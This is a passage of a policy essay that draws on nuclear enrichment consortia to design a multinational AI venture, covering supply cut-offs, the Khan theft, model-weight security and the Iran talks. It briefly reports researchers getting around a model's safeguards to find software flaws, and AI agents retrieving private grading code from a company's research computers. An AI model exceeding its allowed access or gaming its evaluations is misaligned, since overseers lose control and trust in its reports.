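Members cannot store computing time or model access. A power station can usually keep running on the fuel it has if a delivery is three weeks late, but if a company loses access to an AI model for three weeks, every service that depends on the model stops or switches to another one. An AI venture therefore has to be more reliable than an enrichment plant, unless its members hold copies of the model.

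### Nineteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

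Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad. The order made no exemption for allies and applied equally to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). The European Commission objected, as reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

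The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

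The interruption lasted almost 19 days. With no other interruptions, the models would still be available 95 per cent of the time over a year. But users had them for only about 3 of the first 22 days after release, when the models had their greatest advantage over older ones. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost the difference between the best model and the next best, which may be small for office work and large for defending a computer network.

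This is only one case, and it ended quickly. There is no sign that the US government was trying to pressure its allies, and the order also stopped Americans from using the models. But it is good evidence that a host can override every contract with foreign customers overnight because of a security concern it has not explained. An ordinary shareholding would not have helped, since the order made no exception for foreign owners. If a joint laboratory were on American soil, a similar order could stop the partners' engineers from using the model they had helped to build.

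Later events made American supply harder to predict. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), which also reported the end of the Anthropic order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, says OpenAI got permission for a broad release on 8 July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that companies now need the government's approval in practice, although a presidential order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing.

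In August, the administration reportedly completed its framework for releasing advanced models but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The partners cannot sensibly estimate how reliable an American-hosted supply would be until they know the answers.

### Backing the promise

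A treaty could give each member a fixed quota and forbid the host to apply its export controls to the members' shares. The IAEA group thought nuclear partners might similarly demand advance consent from suppliers to transfers, and fuel "free of 'national flags'", meaning no outside government could veto its use. Consent would depend on the buyer meeting agreed conditions, such as good security. A treaty quota would cost little, and a host that cut off a member would be breaking an agreement with another government as well as with a customer. But the quota would not move any chips out of the host's reach.

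Reserve capacity in a second country would guarantee partners their share. The IAEA group compared its proposed fuel reserve with the emergency oil stocks that many industrial countries must keep. Computing time can't be stored, so an AI reserve would have to consist of working machines with an up-to-date copy of the model. The venture could use them for interruptible work, such as experiments, until a member needs them. If the reserve added 20 per cent to the cost of the machines and the interruptible work were worth three-quarters of that, the net cost of the protection would be 5 per cent of the cost of the machines.

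Like any back-up supplier, the reserve's operator must be outside the host's jurisdiction and have its own staff and its own authority to start the service. The June order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so an American company's data centre in Canada or Germany would not have protected Canadians or Germans.

In escrow, an independent keeper holds something and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Here the keeper would hold a locked copy of the weights in the second country and unlock it there if the host stopped the service. The copy has to be in that country before any dispute, because the host could forbid its export afterwards. The keeper also needs every new version, or members will receive an outdated model.

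The founders would have to choose which model to put in escrow. The IAEA group faced a similar choice over which form of fuel to keep in a reserve. Uranium in the chemical form that enrichment plants use would suit many customers, but it is the easiest form to enrich further. Finished fuel is safer, but it has to be designed for each reactor. A base model is like the uranium, because members could adapt it to almost any purpose. A finished model with safeguards would be less flexible and somewhat safer, though someone with the weights could still retrain it.

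The conditions for release must also let the keeper act as quickly as AI requires. A keeper that waited for a lengthy investigation would have been useless in June 2026. The treaty could require the keeper to restore service in the second country after, say, 72 hours, while keeping the weights locked and leaving the question of fault until later. It would also need an exception for real emergencies, such as a model that has started helping attackers. Otherwise the reserve would keep a dangerous model running after the host had good reason to stop it.

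Compensation is the weakest protection for a member that needs the output itself. Iran got $1.6 billion for a loan of $1 billion, but only after 17 years, and France held the money throughout the dispute. Assuming $330 million was paid in 1986 and the rest in 1991, the return was about 3 per cent a year. American prices rose about 2.8-fold over the same period, so the repayment bought little more than half as much as the original loan would have.

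An AI venture could keep a compensation fund in a third country that automatically pays members for each day without service. The payments might discourage a host from cutting members off for commercial advantage, and would help members buy a replacement if one existed. They would probably not stop a host that believed its security was at risk. For members that depend on the models every day, the best combination is a treaty quota and a foreign reserve that holds a locked copy of the weights, plus compensation for whatever these fail to cover.

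### Dividing a shortage

Suppose five countries share a venture with 100 units of computing capacity, and a fire destroys 40 units. The table compares three ways of dividing the remaining 60.

| Member | Normal quota | Equal percentage cut | Minimum of 6 units each, then the rest in proportion | Host served first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 40 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 40.0 |
| B | 25 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 8.3 |
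| C | 15 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| D | 12 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| E | 8 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

An equal percentage cut is the simplest rule, and gives everyone 60 per cent of their quota. But the smallest member would get only 4.8 units, and it may need at least 6 to keep its hospitals and government services running. The rule in the fourth column gives everyone 6 units, then divides the other 30 in proportion to the rest of each quota. Serving the host first leaves the other four with a third of their normal supply, so they would have good reason to build national clusters.

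A joint training run complicates all three rules. If the run needs 50 of the remaining 60 units, the members have only 10 left for everything else. The treaty should state in advance whether the venture must pause training during a shortage. Otherwise a large member that mainly wants the next model could outvote small members that need the current one.

A political cut-off needs a different rule. Suppose half of the 100 units are in country A, which bars everyone else from using them, and the other 50 are abroad. If the venture still divides those 50 by the normal quotas, A gets another 20, for a total of 70. The other four partners share 30 units, half of what they were promised, and A has gained 30 by breaking the agreement.

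The treaty should instead deduct the capacity A has taken from A's quota. A already has more than its 40 units, so it gets nothing from the sites abroad. The other four divide all 50 units there and receive 83 per cent of their quotas: 20.8, 12.5, 10 and 6.7 units. A has 10 units too many, for which it could owe compensation. If all the machines had been in country A, as Eurodif's were in France, the other four would have had nothing to divide.

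## Controlling what partners can learn

A joint venture needs people who understand its technology, and any of them might take that knowledge elsewhere. In the 1970s an engineer at a Dutch contractor in Urenco's centrifuge programme took designs that helped Pakistan build a bomb, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### The Khan theft

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) recounts that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting. He had no official clearance for the site, but he went back many times with his employers' consent.

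Khan may not have taken the job in order to spy. *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, reports no grounds to believe he collected information for Pakistan before 1975. Laufer's chronology suggests he started earlier. India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year UCN asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs.

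Khan also took documents home, where he and his wife translated them. He asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw secret drawings at Khan's home and began warning others in 1974, according to Bannink. FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copied designs and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan had little industry and had to buy the parts abroad. Khan's new laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after his return. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

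Khan then began to sell through the procurement network he had built. Laufer reports that Iran received more than 2,000 components by 1995. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges, parts for 200 more and plans for a bomb, and reportedly paid over $100 million. The transfers to North Korea are much less certain. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president soon pardoned him. A Dutch court had sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons.

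### Which controls failed

Vetting failed first. *Part 1* gives conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance, one that he could see only "restricted" documents and the other that he was cleared up to "secret". In either case, the Dutch authorities assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see centrifuge technology. The clearance system was designed to protect state secrets in general, not to stop nuclear proliferation. Nobody seems to have reviewed Khan's position after the Indian test, although the test gave a Pakistani engineer an obvious new motive.

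Using a subcontractor made supervision harder. FDO belonged to a larger engineering company that worked for UCN, one of three national partners in Urenco. FDO nevertheless held a great deal of the technology. A secret Dutch inquiry in 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, according to the Dutch radio programme Argos (2005). Security at the Almelo plant was also lax. The centrifuge building had a snack shop, and workers without full clearance regularly passed through, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*.

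The three governments divided responsibility for security, as the British energy minister Norman Lamont explained to parliament in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). They had agreed on minimum standards, but each applied them on its own territory. A citizen of any other country could see confidential information only if Urenco's Joint Committee agreed. The Dutch never asked the committee about Khan and did not tell it when he left for Pakistan. They first reported the breach in June 1979, three and a half years later, after German television had broadcast the story.

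That silence may have helped Pakistan. In December 1977 it ordered about 20 inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British company. The company shipped them the following August. The MP Tam Dalyell argued that British officials might have understood the purpose of the order sooner if they had known about Khan. Lamont pointed out that inverters also have ordinary industrial uses. Britain did not require an export licence for this kind of inverter until November 1978, so a warning would have helped only if the government had also changed its rules.

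Foreign intelligence services may have been another obstacle. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. An intelligence service may learn more from a suspect who stays free, but partners in a joint venture need more urgently to end the suspect's access. Their agreement could require this within hours, whatever the police or intelligence services decide.

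### What Urenco changed

In June 1979 the Joint Committee asked Urenco to review its security. In September the committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle but that the partners had to apply them properly. It agreed to monitor compliance more closely, with regular reports from the three countries' security authorities, and asked experts to study some detailed improvements. The British government gave parliament no details, which makes the reforms hard to judge. The Dutch government showed its parliament an adapted version of the inquiry in 1980 and released the original only in December 2005, according to the page for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

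The changes did not prevent a second theft. Bannink recounts that between 1985 and 1990 former employees of the German company MAN copied designs of Urenco's newest centrifuge and sold them to Iraq. MAN was then the main shareholder of Uranit, the German partner, and they made the copies at Uranit's office. The German partner therefore had weak controls, as the Dutch one did.

### Eurochemic published its designs

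*Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Pollack, 2011) traces North Korea's reprocessing technology to Eurochemic and calls the case "more like a giveaway" than a theft. The evidence comes from a 1994 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. By 1970, Eurochemic had published outline drawings of its plant, flow charts and operating results, partly through the IAEA. North Korea later built a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and used it to separate plutonium for bombs.

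It is hard to know how much the publications helped North Korea. Scheinman notes that reprocessing was much more widely known than enrichment and used more conventional industrial methods, so it could have found some of the information elsewhere. But a description of a complete working plant would have saved its engineers many experiments.

Eurochemic was open because it was meant to teach its members. The founders of an AI venture would also have to decide how open to be if they modelled it on a scientific laboratory such as CERN, where researchers expect to publish. They could publish methods for testing models and keep secret the methods for making them more capable. Some research would fit both descriptions, so they would need someone to review papers before publication.

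### Disaster or model?

Pollack was responding to the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had proposed putting all enrichment under multinational control and cited Urenco as an example. Pollack asked whether there had ever been "a bigger disaster for nonproliferation", and named Brazil, Iraq, Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea among the countries that had benefited from Urenco's technology. The IAEA group had taken almost the opposite view in 2005, a year after Khan's confession. It thought Urenco had shown that a multinational plant could work, and that strong oversight and dividing expertise among the partners could make it extremely difficult for one of them to break away.

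The two judgements are about different dangers. Since 1993 Urenco has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany, so a government that left would have trouble making new machines alone. But this division protects much less against an employee who copies documents and sells them to an outsider. In its analysis, the group expected the risk of technology spreading to rise with the partners' access to it, which supports Pollack on this point.

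Pollack has the stronger case on the historical record. Urenco's technology helped new countries to enrich uranium, while it is hard to identify a weapons programme that Urenco's structure prevented. The IAEA group's praise is better evidence about how to manage a joint company than about how to protect its secrets.

### Did joint ownership cause the leak?

On the day of the Lamont debate, another British MP, Whitney, defended Urenco, arguing that Khan had never worked for it and that the Dutch authorities were to blame (Hansard 1979). This defence is reasonable. The Dutch had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s, and a purely national programme could have hired the same contractor and relied on the same vetting. The joint rules were stricter because they gave two other governments a say in whether Khan could see the designs.

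But joint ownership allowed one country's mistake to expose another country's work, since a purely Dutch programme would have had no German designs for Khan to translate. How much this mattered depends on which design Pakistan used, and the sources disagree. Laufer writes that Pakistan adapted its first centrifuge from a German model. Argos and Bannink trace the machines later found in Iran and Libya to a Dutch model.

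National secrecy has often failed too. Klaus Fuchs, who had come with the British team, and David Greenglass, an American soldier, both passed secrets from the wartime American bomb project to the Soviet Union. A Dutch national programme would probably have leaked too, but it would have had fewer secrets to lose. In a joint venture, a lapse by the weakest partner's security service can expose every partner's secrets, unless the partners give one body authority over every site and contractor.

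Urenco's rule on outsiders would be hard for an AI venture to copy, because many good AI researchers would be citizens of countries outside the venture and voting on each of them would be slow. The founders could require a vote only for the few jobs that involve the most valuable secrets.

### Black boxes and their price

In a black-box arrangement, a country can use a machine, or even host a whole plant, without learning how the technology works. Urenco's plant in New Mexico operates this way. The Enrichment Technology Company makes and installs the centrifuges, and the plant's American staff produce enriched uranium without access to the centrifuge technology. An earlier agreement (UK government, 1990) allowed Urenco to give a planned American venture only the classified information it needed to obtain its licences.

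The French plant that replaced Eurodif's uses the same arrangement. According to the National Academies, France gained half of the centrifuge manufacturer but no right to see its technology. So a partner can be kept from seeing the technology even when it owns as much as all the others together.

The manufacturer does not keep its technology entirely secret. Bannink reports that it has shared a limited amount of classified information with nuclear regulators, who want to be sure the plants are safe. Safety checks would be a bigger problem for secrecy in an AI venture. Outside testers can learn a lot by questioning a model, but they may need to see its training or internal workings to find out whether its answers conceal something. Each independent check would then let more people learn part of the secret.

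France and the United States are also easy cases because both already had nuclear weapons and knew how to enrich uranium by older methods. France also had a strong commercial reason to accept centrifuges it was not allowed to open. The IAEA group estimated that electricity for gaseous diffusion could cost close to $60 for each unit of separative work, when the market price was $90 to $110. Centrifuges use far less electricity. Such sealed machines are less useful to a country that wants to build up its own industry.

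The group expected Eurodif's approach to appeal mainly to countries that wanted fuel but had little interest in the technology. Even for them, it had a drawback when Eurodif decided to replace diffusion with centrifuges, because the partners outside France could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to rely on the French one. The group thought a partner with a large investment might find this unacceptable. In an AI venture, the problem could come up every year, whenever the managers asked members to pay billions for a new training run based on methods they could not examine.

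Sharing the technology makes it easier to attract members but harder to keep them. In the earlier example of a government that fears being cut off, a national programme was worth 70 points and the joint venture's side benefits were worth 5. The government joined if it thought the supply was at least 65 per cent reliable. Suppose that learning the technology is worth another 15 points and later cuts the cost of a national programme from 20 points to 10.

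| | Reliability needed to join | Reliability needed to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 65% | 65% |
| Shared technology | 50% | 75% |

A government joins more readily if it can learn the technology, because membership then brings 20 points of side benefits. But it keeps that knowledge even if it leaves. Once it has learned the technology, its national programme is worth 80 points, and only the original 5 points of side benefits still depend on membership. Nephew and Clawson likewise describe technology sharing as a natural part of nuclear consortia that can become a serious proliferation threat.

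### What an AI venture has to protect

An AI laboratory has several kinds of secrets, and they need different protection.

| Secret | Who needs access | How it leaks | Does a black box work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A few engineers, and the machines that run the model | Hackers or staff copy the files | Yes, if members use the model on the venture's machines |
| Training methods | Most of the researchers | Staff copy code, talk or change jobs | Partly, if each team knows only its own part |
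| Staff know-how | The staff themselves | Experienced people leave | No |
| Outputs | Every user | Someone distils the model | No, though limits on use can slow it down |
| Chip designs | The chip companies | Their staff or suppliers copy the designs | Yes, because the venture can buy finished chips |

Chips are the closest match to Urenco's sealed centrifuges. A member can run thousands of them without knowing how to make one, and even a stolen design is of little use without an advanced chip factory. The venture would have chip designs to protect only if it developed its own chips, as Brundage's plan for highly secure data centres might require.

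Model weights also suit a black box, since members can send questions to the model and receive answers without handling the files. But a theft would do damage much faster than Khan's did. Pakistan needed more than two years to produce enriched uranium using his documents, whereas a thief with the weights and suitable chips could run the model almost at once.

The size of a model's files makes them somewhat harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. If the venture capped data leaving the secure machines at 10 kilobytes a second, copying the whole model over the network would take more than three years, compared with under 12 days at one megabyte a second. Such caps don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the venture must also control who enters the building and what they bring.

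Training methods are harder to contain, because researchers have to know them to improve them, and a useful method may be short enough to remember. The venture can keep its code on secure machines and let each team see only the parts it needs. This would slow research, since people could not easily borrow ideas from other teams or find faults in their work.

A black box cannot protect what experienced staff know. Dalyell thought Khan was valuable to Pakistan because he knew the practical details of metallurgy and engineering, since the basic physics was already widely understood. In AI, a researcher who has trained several large models knows which approaches failed and how to rescue a failing training run. Pollack suggested, half seriously, that Dutch and German engineers had needed something like the centre that later supported Russian scientists. An AI venture could similarly offer good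 long-term jobs, and pay people for a period after they leave if they agree not to join a rival programme.

### Distillation through the front door

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

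Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The American official had an interest in blaming distillation and the developers had an interest in playing it down, so neither account settles the question.

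Distillation would be harder for a joint venture to detect than for a private company, because the venture's members are entitled to use the model heavily. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, most of them the larger model's own answers. If a member country had 10 million users who each asked five questions a day, they would receive 50 million answers a day, and 800,000 is 1.6 per cent of that. Training on that many answers would not reproduce a frontier model, but it could noticeably improve a weaker one.

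To detect distillation (training another model on the joint model's answers), the venture could look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of accounts asking systematic questions about the same skill. It could also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, although this would make the answers harder for honest users to check. But a government that ran the service for its own citizens could collect the answers they receive without creating any unusual accounts. The treaty therefore needs a clear rule on whether members may train national models on joint outputs. Some distillation might be worth allowing, because it would give members useful smaller models without giving them the joint model's weights.

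### How strong the protection must be

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model and proposed five levels of security, each defined by the attackers that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and malicious insiders |
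| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

RAND recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It expected protection against the most capable states, which it calls security level 5, to need much more investment over several years. A model that several governments built together would be a top-priority target, so the venture would need level 5 from the start.

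Khan's career spanned more than one level, since he started as an ordinary employee and later had a government behind him. By August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium was buying parts. A laboratory that can stop a greedy employee may not be able to stop one whose government provides money, equipment and a safe place to go.

Later evidence suggests that leading companies improved their security but were still some way from level 5. In May 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights and required two people to approve access, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's policy at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

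In 2026 the security company Cathedral reported that its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Anthropic replied that the intrusion was limited and had not reached model weights, source code or conversations (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). The weights were apparently much better protected than the office systems. But the agents got in through a supplier, and Urenco also lost its secrets through a contractor.

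On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. A security plan that concentrates on weights leaves a gap, because a recorded meeting could reveal training methods, plans or supplier names without anyone touching a protected computer.

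AI agents are also becoming insiders. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A venture that uses agents for research will have to limit what each agent can read and send, as it does for staff.

### How the risk grows with access

A simple model shows why the number of people and states matters. Suppose that each person who knows the whole secret has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that each state with such people has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a wider failure, for instance because hackers enter its systems or its government decides to take the technology. If all these events are independent, the chance of at least one complete leak in *t* years is

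**1 − (0.9995ⁿ × 0.98ˢ)ᵗ**

where *n* is the number of people and *s* the number of states. The table starts with 100 people in each state. The last two rows assume that the venture still has nine members but restricts the whole secret to 20 people.

| Arrangement | People who know the whole secret | States where they work | Chance of a complete leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
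| National programme | 100 | 1 | 7% | 30% |
| Three partners share everything | 300 | 3 | 19% | 65% |
| Nine partners share everything | 900 | 9 | 47% | 96% |
| Nine partners, with compartments | 20 | 2 | 5% | 22% |
| Nine partners, with a black box | 20 | 1 | 3% | 14% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact numbers. If nine partners share everything, a leak within five years is almost certain. With strict compartments, the same nine partners can have a lower risk of a leak than a careless national programme. Once only 20 people know the whole secret, most of the remaining risk comes from the states. In the last row, cutting the number of people from 20 to 10 would lower the five-year risk only from 14 to 12 per cent.

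Dividing a secret into compartments makes it less likely that all of it leaks, though people can still leak the parts they know. Suppose the other 880 staff work in ten groups of 88, and each group knows a different tenth of the secret. The chance that at least one person leaks something within five years is 89 per cent. If leaks are independent, the chance that all ten parts leak in that time is about one in ten million.

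Breaches of the compartments would not be independent. Khan worked for a contractor, translated another country's designs, visited the plant and asked colleagues for photographs, so he crossed most of the boundaries that should have contained him. A hacker who takes over the system that manages passwords could open all ten compartments at once. If this kind of shared failure has a 2 per cent chance each year, it alone creates a risk of almost 10 per cent over five years, and the figure of one in ten million, which assumes independence, no longer matters. Giving each compartment its own password system would protect the venture more than adding an eleventh compartment.

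The founders also have to decide which members may learn the training methods. Sharing them with countries that already have frontier laboratories adds less danger, because those countries know many of the methods, and it may be the only way to get their best researchers to work together. A member that mainly wants a reliable model can receive it as a black box, with the same guarantee of supply and a trusted outside team to check the technical claims. Bridge powers will be the hardest to satisfy, because they have the talent to use the methods and many would join partly to learn them. The venture could first give their researchers full access to the work on testing and security, and admit them to the training methods only after their governments had accepted joint inspections of staff, contractors and computer systems.

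## Choosing a host and preparing for seizure

A host that wants the joint technology can send soldiers to seize the plant, so it does not have to steal the technology secretly. In the IAEA group's example of such a breakout, the host also leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this withdrawal ends its inspection agreement. How much the host would gain from a seizure depends mainly on whether it could already have built such a plant alone.

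### Three kinds of site

The group considered placing a joint plant in a state that already has the technology, in a state that does not, or on a site with extraterritorial status, where a special agreement limits the host's jurisdiction.

| Site | What the host gains by seizing it | Main objection | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the technology | More of what it already has | Looks discriminatory | A cluster in the United States |
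| State without the technology | An option it did not have before | Could create a new nuclear-armed state | A cluster in a country with no frontier laboratory |
| Extraterritorial site | Depends on the country around it | The agreement may not hold in a crisis | A data centre with an embassy's legal protections |

The objection to the safest choice is serious because sensitive plants are already so concentrated. In 2005 all but two of the world's reprocessing plants were in nuclear-armed states or in states outside the treaty. Putting joint plants there too would add to a concentration that many other governments already resent. The group also said that material from a joint plant in a nuclear-armed state could end up in that state's weapons programme.

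Choosing a host that already has the technology is less safe for AI than for enrichment. A country with nuclear weapons gains little by seizing another enrichment plant, but a joint AI project is supposed to produce the best model in the world, so even the United States would gain something by taking it.

Extraterritorial status has a small precedent in computing. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre with protections like an embassy's. A joint AI venture could ask for the same, so that the host's police and courts had no authority inside. This would do little against troops, but it would help against a legal order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, as long as the company running the site was not itself subject to the host's law.

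### The dispute over where Iran would enrich

Iran has been the real-world test of these choices since 2023, when the physicist Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, proposed a joint enrichment venture for the Middle East. According to Responsible Statecraft's *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*, they drew on Urenco and on the inspection agency that Brazil and Argentina share. Experts from each member would visit the others' plants, and the governments would jointly make any decision that might affect proliferation. Iran had offered looser partnerships in 2005.

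In May 2025, the idea came up in talks between Iran and the United States on limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Accounts differ on whether Iran or Oman, the mediator, suggested it first. Several versions followed within a month.

| Version | Where enrichment would happen | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian, May 2025 | Iran | Low enrichment only, with exports to partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates; foreign oversight on site; no end date |
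| American, 31 May 2025 | Left open in the text, but American officials wanted it outside Iran | Iran temporarily enriches to no more than 3 per cent and stops using its underground plants |
| Princeton researchers, June 2025 | Oman | Iran makes and operates the centrifuges |
| Gulf island, June 2025 | An island that Iran hoped would be one of its own | Each side could describe the location in its own way |

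The Iranian terms come from Iran International and the American ones from Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*. Under the American terms, Iran could continue some enrichment at home while the partners built the joint plant, but would have to stop once the plant opened.

Location caused much more trouble than membership or inspection. An Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran "may warrant consideration" but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". *Island vibes* (Sinaiee, 2025) reported that on 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question". Mousavian described it as a national humiliation for Iran to be denied a right that other treaty members have.

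The island was an attempt to get around this by letting Iran say that it was still enriching uranium while the United States said that no enrichment was happening on Iranian soil. Iranian officials planned to propose Kish or Qeshm, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. The wording might have satisfied both governments, but both islands lie just off the Iranian coast, so Iranian troops could have reached the plant long before anyone else's.

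The Princeton plan did more to reduce the danger. *Peace through power* (Schram, 2025) summarises the plan: Iranian technicians would run the plant in Oman, Saudi Arabia would prepare the uranium and store the enriched product, and the United Arab Emirates would host the head office. If Oman seized the plant, it would have neither the technicians nor a factory for spare parts. Iran would have both, but the plant and its product would be in other countries. The plan's weak point is that Iran's factory could also supply a secret plant at home.

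### From the strikes of 2025 to the talks of late 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in, while the talks were still going on. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The consortium idea survived for a time. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, appeared to support it, according to Iran International. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel's war on Iran broke the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* argued that it could still work if Washington accepted limited enrichment in Iran.

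By February 2026 Iran was again proposing a national programme. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, describes an offer to pause enrichment for several years and then enrich to as much as 20 per cent for research reactors. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered free reactor fuel instead. He said the Iranians called this an assault on their dignity. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after the last meeting.

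A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June. It left enrichment to a final agreement. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. Fighting resumed about two weeks after the deal was announced.

In the autumn the two governments argued mainly about Iran's own enrichment and its existing uranium. In September Iran reportedly offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party (Harisi, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, 2026). In November its security chief insisted that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Qatar and Pakistan were meanwhile promoting a 3.67 per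 cent limit on enrichment in Iran (Sputnik, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

The talks had stalled by 21 November. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that Washington wanted written guarantees against any future enrichment. On 1 December, Higashi (2026) wrote in *An Iran-US deal is still possible* that mediators were still at work, and that the United States wanted one comprehensive deal while Iran wanted a series of steps.

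The consortium therefore no longer seems to be under negotiation, at least for now. None of the main demands reported since February 2026 involves a joint plant, though the mediators' texts are secret and one of them may still mention it. A long suspension could revive the idea, because the partners would have time to build a plant elsewhere before Iran was due to start enriching again.

### Foreign staff and the size of the plant

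Supporters of a consortium expect Saudi and Emirati experts to notice things that inspectors might miss. A host that wanted to cheat would have to deceive or expel these experts, and expelling them would warn all its neighbours at once. The IAEA group also thought that a multinational staff could hinder breakout.

Nephew and Clawson reply that the danger comes from having the machines in Iran at all, whoever operates them. Even American inspectors would not solve the problem, since Iran could take them hostage and use them as human shields. Nephew and Clawson advise Washington to judge every centrifuge and every kilogram of uranium as if Iran will one day seize it. They would also keep the full set of IAEA inspections and bar any transfer of advanced centrifuge technology to Iran.

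The table helps to explain their caution. It shows how long a plant big enough to supply one large reactor would take to enrich uranium for a bomb, if the host could use all the plant's capacity at once. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, according to Davenport. Judging by Italy's share of Eurodif, the plant would need a capacity of about 125,000 separative work units a year.

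| Starting material | Separative work for one bomb | Time at a plant that supplies one large reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 4,800 units | 14 days |
| Reactor fuel at 3.5 per cent | About 1,800 units | 5 days |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | About 60 units | 4 hours |

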